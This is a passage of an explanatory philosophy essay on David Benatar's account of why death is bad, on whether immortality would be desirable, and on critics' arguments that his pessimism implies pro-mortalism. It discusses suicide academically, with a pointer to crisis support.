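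The annihilation account may also help with a puzzle from Lucretius, a Roman follower of Epicurus. He observed that the ages before our birth are nothing to us, and asked why the time after our death should be any different. Someone born twenty years later than she might have been misses twenty years, just like someone who dies twenty years early, but only the early death seems bad. Timmerman notes that Benatar doesn't himself use the puzzle as an objection to the deprivation account. On the annihilation account, though, the two cases differ because only the early death destroys someone.

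Benatar's most direct support comes from a thought experiment by the philosopher Frances Kamm. Her "Limbo Man" has a fixed amount of good life left. He could live it straight through, but he prefers to spend a long time in a coma and live the rest after he wakes. This gives him no extra good and only delays the moment when everything is over. If his preference makes sense, the end must be bad for some reason besides the goods it takes away. Benatar says that annihilation, unless something overrides this, is "best delayed as long as possible", because nobody can recover from it.

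Limbo Man is hard to interpret. Timmerman suspects that people who sympathize with him are imagining extra benefits, such as seeing a child graduate. Rebello suggests that people who would refuse the coma may likewise be thinking of the friends they would miss. Kamm herself doesn't think Limbo Man's preference is rational, because she says someone who cares about the goods of life should want them sooner and find them "irresistible". So the thought experiment shows at most that some people want to delay the end for its own sake, and they may be wrong to want this.

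### Diego's choice

Timmerman argues that if annihilation is bad in itself, it must be worth putting up with something less bad to avoid it. He imagines Diego, who is dying of abdominal cancer and has nothing but pain ahead of him. Diego can either die painlessly now or become immortal, suffer for a while, and then exist forever in a state that is neither good nor bad for him. Timmerman stipulates that the suffering is very slightly less bad than annihilation, however bad that is. On Benatar's account, Diego should therefore choose to suffer. But he would gain only an existence with nothing good in it, and Timmerman thinks choosing to suffer for that would be a simple mistake. He concludes that annihilation is not bad in itself.

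The claim that annihilation is best delayed leads to a second version. If delay is worth something, it must be worth some small amount of pain, say a millisecond of intense pain for an extra week. Diego takes the deal this week, and next week he has the same reason to take it again. If he always accepts, he endures infinite pain to keep existing, which Timmerman calls absurd.

The second version seems less damaging than the first. Diego's total pain is infinite only because his life is. It adds up to about one second every nineteen years, which hardly sounds like torment.

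Timmerman considers several replies on Benatar's behalf. Benatar could say that the value of delaying annihilation shrinks over time, which would limit how much pain is worth enduring for it. Timmerman finds this ad hoc, and some pain would still be worth enduring. Benatar could instead give up the claim about delay and hold that annihilation is equally bad whenever it comes. But everyone dies eventually, so the badness of annihilation would then give nobody a reason to die later rather than now. Or he could say that annihilation is bad only because of what it leads to or prevents. But then it would not make death any worse for someone with nothing good ahead, and those were the cases he wanted it to explain.

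Kamm suggests that the extra time might work only as a tie-breaker. If so, even a pinprick would be worse than annihilation, and Diego should die. But annihilation would then be far too small a harm to make a doomed person's death a serious evil. Finally, Benatar might say that pain and annihilation are too different to compare. Timmerman answers that they can be compared, because an eternity of agony is clearly worse than annihilation. If Benatar says that the comparison is clear only at the extremes, Timmerman objects that any boundary would be arbitrary. This objection is not very strong, since nobody can say exactly how many headaches would be worse than losing a finger, yet both are still bad.

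Benatar could also accept that Diego should endure some pain. Timmerman thinks most people with no theory to defend would disagree, though he admits he isn't certain.

### The hard cases without annihilation

Benatar would have less reason to accept that result if the deprivation account could handle the hard cases by itself, and Timmerman thinks it can. The man would have died even if the first assassin had missed, but he would have lived for decades if neither had fired, so the two shootings together were very bad for him. Similarly, a cancer patient may lose little by dying today but a great deal by having become ill.

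Timmerman also thinks that how sad a death is need not match how bad it is. Suzy has a heart defect and will die within a month. A foolish friend wants to make her death less bad for her, so he hires someone to torture her for the rest of her life if she recovers. The nearest course of events in which she survives is now horrible, so by the formula her death is no longer bad for her. But she has as much to be sad about as before, because she is still missing the long, happy life she might have had with a healthy heart. This is convincing, and it removes much of the support for annihilation. People can mourn a doomed patient for the life she should have had, even if dying deprived her of nothing more.

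Timmerman argues that death is usually worse for a newborn than for a teenager. He imagines that his parents had to choose whether he would die painlessly on the day he was born or at sixteen. He would want them to choose sixteen, since he would at least have had those years. He concludes that people who disagree are counting the harm a teenager's death does to everyone else. Readers who are not persuaded can give the newborn's loss less weight because a baby has so little psychological connection with the adult it would become. Benatar draws on this idea, from the philosopher Jeff McMahan, and it does not depend on annihilation being bad.

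There are other explanations for why a late birth seems less bad than an early death. Nagel argued that nobody could have been born much earlier than they were, because the earlier child would have been someone else. Others think it is rational to care more about future pleasures than past ones. Annihilation explains only why an early death is worse than a late birth, whereas most people think a late birth is not bad at all.

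Another critic, McClure, argues in *Death and Prudential Deprivation* that dying is sometimes bad and sometimes not bad in any way. He holds that a future is bad for someone if and only if a better one was open to her at the time, and he treats death as an empty future with a value of zero. Death is therefore bad for a woman whose life was good and getting better, since living on would have been worth more than zero, but not for a woman whose life was worse than nothing and would only have got worse.

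Benatar can fairly reply that this assumes what he denies, that only future wellbeing counts. McClure also gives the example of someone who dies for an instant and then carries on with a good life. Her annihilation hardly seems bad for her. But Benatar objects to the irreversible end of a person, and hers was reversed. McClure says that the permanence of death is irrelevant, but it is central to Benatar's objection.

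### Living forever

If death is bad, it may seem that people should want to live forever, but they have little prospect of doing so. Rebello mentions organizations that are trying to extend human lives indefinitely, but the Earth will probably not last forever, and the universe will eventually become unable to support life. Few philosophers today defend the old arguments for an afterlife.

Whether immortality would be good is a separate question. Bernard Williams argued that it would not be, using the example of Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek. She has lived for an extra three hundred years thanks to an elixir, has grown bored with everything, and refuses another dose. According to Pereira (2020), in *Is Immortality Desirable?*, the argument depends on "categorical desires", which give a person a reason to stay alive. Wanting to finish a novel can be one, unlike wanting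 lunch if she is going to be alive anyway. Williams thought that an immortal person would run out of categorical desires. She might escape boredom by changing completely, but he argued that the person who lived on would then no longer be her.

*Should I Choose to Never Die?* quotes Williams as saying that immortality would be intolerable, but also that death "is reasonably regarded as an evil". These claims are consistent, because people can die too soon even if it would be bad never to die.

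In *Life Is Good*, published in The Philosophers' Magazine, John Martin Fischer disagrees with Williams. He does not see why he would lose interest in physics if he broke it up with walks, dinners, films and the piano, as a farmer rotates crops. He adds that even a life with no projects left could be worth choosing, just as a bored passenger on a long flight, with only crosswords and a snack to look forward to, doesn't want the plane to explode.

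Fischer also borrows a test from Nagel. Suppose that every Monday you can choose between another week in good health and a painless death. Fischer would always choose the week, and he says this amounts to choosing to live forever. That inference is too quick, because even if he is sure what he would choose next Monday, he can't be sure what he would choose ten million years from now. The test does show how much difference it makes to be able to stop. Fischer ends by asking for a few million years to see how it goes.

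Benatar's own view is close to this. Klampfer (2024), in *Miserable, Meaningless Lives and Unwelcome Deaths*, describes him as holding that immortality is terrible, like life and death. Benatar is more hopeful in the book, where he writes that immortality would be bad under many circumstances, but that under some conditions "the option of immortality would be good". He counts our lack of that option as part of the human predicament. *Let's Read* summarizes the conditions as lasting youth, the freedom to end one's life, and enough activities that stay interesting when repeated. Company would presumably matter too, since a lone immortal would outlive everyone she loved.

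Benatar classes the view that immortality would be bad as an optimistic one, because it makes mortality seem less bad. Rebello similarly says that philosophers who argue for this view usually want to reconcile us to dying. Their motive doesn't refute them, but Benatar is right that the option of immortality would be worth having, because someone who could die whenever she chose would not have to endure the boredom Williams describes. It is also easy to say what people would do with another fifty healthy years, whereas it was hard to say what they would do with cosmic meaning.

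### Whether existence is good in itself

Benatar's conditions for a good immortality are mostly about what the life would contain, but his case against death depends on ceasing to exist being bad even when further life would contain nothing good. It matters whether we call this a separate evil or say that death deprives people of one more good, namely existence, though Benatar says it doesn't.

Nagel thought existence was a good. If we take away all the good and bad experiences in a life, he said, what remains is "emphatically positive". That would explain why it is better to die later, because each extra year would add more of this good. Klampfer argues that Benatar cannot say this without contradicting his antinatalism. That seems overstated, because given the basic asymmetry, existence could be good for the people who have it and still be no reason to create them. However, every life would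 then contain this good at every moment, and Benatar did not count it when he argued that all lives are bad. To keep both views, he would need it to be large enough to make death a grave evil for people with nothing else to lose, but too small to make any life good.

Alternatively, Benatar could say that existing is not good but that destroying a person is bad, just as breaking a promise is bad even though making and keeping one may be no better than never having made it. This fits the basic asymmetry, but it does not explain why it is better to be annihilated later. A promise broken in ten years is still broken, and annihilation is as permanent at ninety as at thirty. To want it later, Diego would have to think the extra years were worth having, and since they contain nothing good, existence itself would have to make them so. Someone who would accept a day of toothache for a century of such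 years believes that existence does make them worth having, but Timmerman would refuse the trade.

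## Suicide and why a bad life may be worth continuing

Benatar holds that every human life is bad but that some lives are still worth continuing. Several critics argue that this is inconsistent because his premises lead to pro-mortalism, the view that it is better for people to cease to exist than to go on living. Benatar rejects pro-mortalism. The dispute is about what his view implies, and it gives nobody a reason to die. Anyone having thoughts of suicide should contact a crisis line or someone they trust.

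### Benatar's view of suicide

Benatar rejects the views that suicide is always wrong and that it is always irrational. He told Ohlin (2017) that suicide is a reasonable response to some features of the human predicament but not to others. Death ends suffering, but it doesn't supply cosmic meaning, and it often deprives people of terrestrial meaning they could still have had. So he does not think suicide is typically an answer to the feeling that life is pointless.

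Benatar considers suicide reasonable when going on is no longer in the person's overall interests and no other consideration outweighs this. In a passage that Sušnik quotes from the book, he says that suicide is inappropriate, other things being equal, if the quality of the life is above the level that makes it worth continuing. He thinks people can fall below that level without being in the last stages of a terminal illness. But even where he considers suicide reasonable, he calls it tragic because of what the person and their family and friends lose.

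Benatar adds that the life must be "judged in the right way", which is a demanding requirement. Leak quotes him as saying that people overestimate the quality of their lives much more often than they underestimate it. That may be true in general, but it is a poor guide to people thinking about suicide. Many of them are depressed, and depression makes both the past and the future look worse than they are. Benatar accepts that many people who killed themselves, including many young people, did so irrationally. He also points out that suicide is irreversible, which is a reason to distrust the judgment that one's life is not worth continuing.

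Benatar thinks several things count in favour of continuing even a bad life. People who already exist have an interest in continuing to exist, and death annihilates them. They would lose whatever terrestrial meaning the coming years would have brought, and the people who love them would grieve. Their own view of their lives also matters, even if it is too optimistic, because someone who thinks her life is going well usually enjoys it more. Benatar gives some weight even to irrational attitudes. He says a fear of heights is relevant to whether someone should take the cableway up Table Mountain, even if the fear is irrational, and a fear of death is relevant to suicide in the same way.

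Sušnik points out that the grief of the bereaved is a different kind of reason from the rest. It can be a very strong reason to stay alive, but it does not show that staying alive is better for the person herself. In a conversation with the podcaster Sam Harris, Benatar agreed to set this grief aside when discussing whether staying alive is better for the person.

### Why starting needs a better reason

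Benatar thinks a life has to be better to be worth starting than to be worth continuing. His main reason is that a person who already exists has something to lose, while nobody has an interest in being brought into existence, so a couple who decide not to have a child deprive no one.

In ordinary life, a good reason not to start something is not always a good enough reason to stop. A woman might sensibly turn down a job in a distant town because its winters are long and dark. If she had taken it and stayed ten years, she might just as sensibly decide not to leave. The winters would be no better, but she would have friends there, and moving would be expensive and painful.

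The difficulty of suicide is also part of Benatar's case against having children. Smilansky had argued that parents may reasonably take the risk of creating someone, since a person whose life turns out badly can almost always end it. Benatar called this callous, because even a person whose life has become terrible faces an agonizing choice and has to think of those left behind. He is right, and this is a good reason to set a higher standard for starting a life, because nobody can easily undo the decision. Parents also take the risk with someone else's life.

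People who already exist cannot avoid the predicament. Benatar advises them not to pass it on by having children, to create what terrestrial meaning they can, and to enjoy themselves within the limits of morality. He recommends an outlook he calls "pragmatic pessimism", which allows for "distractions from reality, but not denials of it" (quoted in Klampfer). A pragmatic pessimist may at times feel despair or even rage about the human condition, but does not dwell on it to the point of being "perpetually gloomy and dysfunctional". Benatar also told Ohlin that people should laugh, and he put jokes in the book's notes.

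Klampfer doubts that anyone could keep this attitude up, or that it is even coherent. But it doesn't seem so difficult, since people with incurable illnesses often know their prognosis and still enjoy an evening with friends. It is less clear why Benatar prefers this attitude to what he calls pragmatic optimism, in which a person knows about the predicament but keeps that knowledge apart from a generally cheerful outlook. By his own account, thinking well of one's life makes it better, so the pessimist gives up some wellbeing to see things accurately. Benatar could say that the accuracy is worth the loss, or that optimists are more likely to have children.

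### From a bad life to a better death

In *Better to Return Whence We Came*, Sullivan-Bissett (2022) defends an argument she first made with Rafe McGregor in 2012. It applies Benatar's basic asymmetry to death. When a person dies, her future pains are absent, which is good. If the Epicurean view is correct, death deprives her of nothing, so the absence of her future pleasures is not bad. It would follow that death is better for everyone.

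Benatar answered that this conclusion follows from his view only when it is combined with the Epicurean view that death harms nobody, which hardly anybody accepts. He added that anyone who did accept it would have no reason to find pro-mortalism alarming. Sullivan-Bissett replies that Benatar is in no position to dismiss a view for being unpopular, since his own view in *Better Never to Have Been* is unpopular too. That is fair, but there are better reasons to reject the Epicurean view.

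Her other argument is more threatening because it starts from the poor quality of life and does not rely on Epicurus. She defines pro-mortalism as the claim that ceasing to exist would be better for people, and leaves open whether anyone has a duty, or even a rational requirement, to act on it. She argues only that if life is as bad as Benatar says, it is better not to continue it.

Benatar says death is no solution to the human predicament because it leaves our lives without cosmic meaning and also annihilates us. Sullivan-Bissett answers that a partial escape can still be the best option. She gives the example of Jemma, who is hungry and thirsty in a house with water but no food. Drinking will leave Jemma hungry, but she should obviously still drink.

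Benatar also says that annihilation is best delayed, because nobody gets over it. Sullivan-Bissett responds with the example of Jill, whose relationship consists mostly of arguments and verbal abuse and is certain to end in a few months, when she moves across the world. The break-up will be painful whenever it happens. Even if Jill never gets over it, that doesn't give her a reason to put it off, since waiting would only add months of abuse.

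Jill's case is a good reply to the claim that an evil is best delayed simply because it is permanent. But Sullivan-Bissett stipulates that the relationship contains much more bad than good. If Jill were happy with her partner, she would have good reason to enjoy the winter even if the relationship had to end in the spring. So the comparison shows only that people should not want more life if what lies ahead is mostly bad, and Benatar and his optimistic critics disagree about whether it is.

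Klampfer calls the puzzle the Woody Allen Paradox, after the joke that life is full of misery and over much too soon. He asks how it can be rational to want more of something bad. He argues that cosmic meaning can't be the answer, because a person who dies at eighty has no more of it than a person who dies at forty. Terrestrial meaning is more promising, since people who live longer can usually do more for others. But Klampfer thinks Benatar can't rely on it much, because if friendships are as fragile and disappointing as the pessimist believes, they can't be a reliable source of meaning either.

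This goes too far. A tired, badly paid nurse may do her patients a lot of good, and on Benatar's definition that gives her life meaning whether or not she enjoys it. He can therefore be more optimistic about terrestrial meaning than about happiness. But he would still have to say that this meaning benefits her enough to outweigh everything he thinks is wrong with her life.

According to Klampfer, Benatar's premises imply at least an Epicurean indifference to when one dies. He admits that it would be very hard to live with such an attitude. To be indifferent, a person would have to give up every desire that death could frustrate, such as the desire to see her children grow up, and these are the desires that give people reasons to live. He calls the resulting life "fairly unattractive".

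### Leak's arithmetic

Leak grants Benatar both the deprivation and annihilation accounts of why death is bad, but argues that pro-mortalism still follows. He adds up the good and bad things ahead of a person and thinks that, if Benatar's description of human life is right, the total must usually be negative, so death would usually be better for the person than continuing to live.

Benatar has one reply that does not depend on any special theory of death, which is that a life can be bad as a whole even if the years that remain are good. Suppose a man had a dreadful childhood, worth −200, and can now expect decades worth 100. His life as a whole comes to −100, but he has an excellent reason to continue it. Benatar similarly argues that when a person's worst years are still to come, those years do not make the present ones bad.

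Sullivan-Bissett answers that hunger, queues and full bladders are there from the start, so on Benatar's view the earlier years are bad too, though less so. She adds that if the early years were good, pro-mortalism would merely be true of different people at different times. Here she concedes a lot, because the view that most people have good reason to live for most of their lives is much less striking than the claim that everyone would be better off dead. Most people already accept something like the weaker view.

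Leak also considers whether a person's outlook could make the difference. Suppose her future would be worth −20, but her favourable view of it adds 30. It then comes to 10 and is worth continuing. In a passage that Leak quotes, Benatar (2022), in *Misconceived*, a reply to several critics, divides lives into three groups:

- Some lives are above the threshold for being worth continuing even without the benefit of a favourable outlook.
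- Some would be just below the threshold without it, and a favourable outlook may be enough to make them worth continuing.
- Some are so far below the threshold that no outlook could make them worth continuing, even if the person cannot see this.

Leak denies that Benatar can put anyone in the top group, and he puts most people in the bottom one. Benatar says our lives are much worse than we think. Leak looks for an exception by imagining someone in the prime of life with no illness, chronic pain or quarrels. He thinks even that life would be barely worth continuing, and hardly anyone has a life like that.

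Leak moves too quickly from "very poor" to "below the threshold". Much of Benatar's case compares our lives with an ideal, and falling short of an ideal does not mean that the bad in someone's future outweighs the good. But Benatar also argues that pains outweigh pleasures and that people spend far more time wanting things than having them. If he means that the bad outweighs the good at almost every stage of every life, Leak's arithmetic is correct, and only the badness of annihilation can block Leak's conclusion.

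Leak doesn't think the evil of annihilation can justify continuing a bad life. He discusses Limbo Man, who would enter a coma to postpone his end. In a variation that Kamm herself proposed, the man could instead live straight through and have slightly more good in his life, but he would die sooner. Leak thinks this is the sensible choice, so even a small difference in the goods of life matters more than delay. Annihilation may still be a great evil, but it happens to everyone eventually, so someone deciding whether to go on living can only delay it. If delay is worth so little, it can't justify years of a life that is bad on balance.

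### A bare pass

Benatar claims that all human lives are very bad, that some are worth continuing, and that some are not. These claims are consistent, but Sušnik objects that Benatar's reasons never support all three at once.

If lives are very bad because they are short and end in death, it makes sense to say that some very bad lives are worth continuing, since a short life can be. However, everyone's life is short and ends in death, so these facts can't explain why some lives are not worth continuing. If lives are instead very bad because they are so far from perfect, it is easy to believe that some are not worth continuing, but hard to see why any are, since Benatar puts even the best lives near the bottom of the scale.

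Sušnik returns to Benatar's comparison with marking essays and imagines a student who gets a pass and is told that her work is very bad. She may agree that it is far from a first, but she will wonder why it passed. Examiners usually require about half marks for a pass. If Benatar passes lives that score far less, he needs to explain why the pass mark is so low.

Benatar can explain part of it. Someone deciding whether to go on living compares going on with dying. Perfection is not one of her options, so the threshold for going on need not depend on how close her life comes to it. He can say that going on is sometimes the lesser evil, as he does of a bad film that isn't worth walking out of. This answers Sušnik's suggestion that the threshold should be much higher.

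It does not answer the student. If going on is better than dying, it may be because death is terrible or because the life is good, and Sušnik argues that Benatar has not ruled out the second explanation. He mentions David Goodall, an Australian botanist who chose to die in 2018 at 104 and said he had lived "quite a good life until recently". Benatar would have to say that Goodall was mistaken about the first hundred years. Sušnik leaves open whether Goodall was right, but says that if those years were worth continuing, the simplest explanation is that they were good.

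### Running the argument backwards

The critics reason that if lives are very bad, they are not worth continuing. Anyone who accepts this can also argue that since most lives are worth continuing, most are not very bad. Both arguments are valid, so the choice between them depends on whether we are more confident that lives are very bad or that they are worth continuing.

Suppose a teacher with a sore back has a pupil coming this evening and a daughter visiting on Sunday. It seems much more certain that her next year is worth living than that her life is bad because the worst pains outweigh the best pleasures. Benatar will say that the psychological biases affect this judgment too. But he rejects pro-mortalism, so he can hardly deny that lives like hers are worth continuing. He has to say that they can be worth continuing and still be very bad.

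Smilansky had offered a simpler version of the argument, calling the rarity of suicide "a great embarrassment" for Benatar because people would kill themselves more often if life were so bad. Benatar replied that evolution has given people a strong drive to live, which would keep most of them alive even if their lives were not worth continuing. He is right that the rarity of suicide proves little. The teacher's case does not depend on that rarity, because it rests on what her year will contain and not on her urge to survive.

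Leak mentions that pro-mortalism might be a reason to reject antinatalism. But arguing from the falsity of pro-mortalism counts only against the claim that our lives are very bad. It doesn't affect the basic asymmetry, and a philosopher who accepts the asymmetry can think that most lives are well worth continuing and that starting them was still a harm.

### Where the threshold lies

Benatar never says exactly where the threshold for a life worth continuing lies or how many lives are above it, which Klampfer finds disappointing. Benatar does say that the threshold depends on how much suffering one thinks such a life can contain, how much one values continued life, and how great a harm one takes death to be. Klampfer also asks why Benatar judges new lives by the highest standard logically possible but existing lives by a much more human one.

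Suppose a person is above the threshold when they have more good than bad ahead of them. A healthy woman of twenty could then be above it for most of her life, and calling her life bad would mean only that we can imagine a much better one. Benatar would avoid pro-mortalism, but most optimists would disagree with him only about the word "bad".

Benatar could instead set a lower threshold, so that a life with more bad than good ahead is still worth continuing. The excess of bad would then have to be offset by something other than the usual goods, which a person gets more of by dying later. Annihilation does not meet this condition unless existence is itself a good, and Benatar does not count existence as a good when he assesses the quality of our lives.

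The most natural candidate for a reason to continue a bad life is the person's attachment to it, such as her wish to see her son grow up. Klampfer and Sušnik both object that wanting something does not make it good for you, and that a bad film does not become worth watching because you want to know how it ends. But a mother's wish is not much like curiosity about a plot, because being there while her son grows up is good for her. Most parents would put it among the best things in their lives. It can explain why she should go on living through a good deal of pain. But Benatar must also count it when he judges how good her life is, and the more weight he gives it, the harder it is for him to say that her life is bad.
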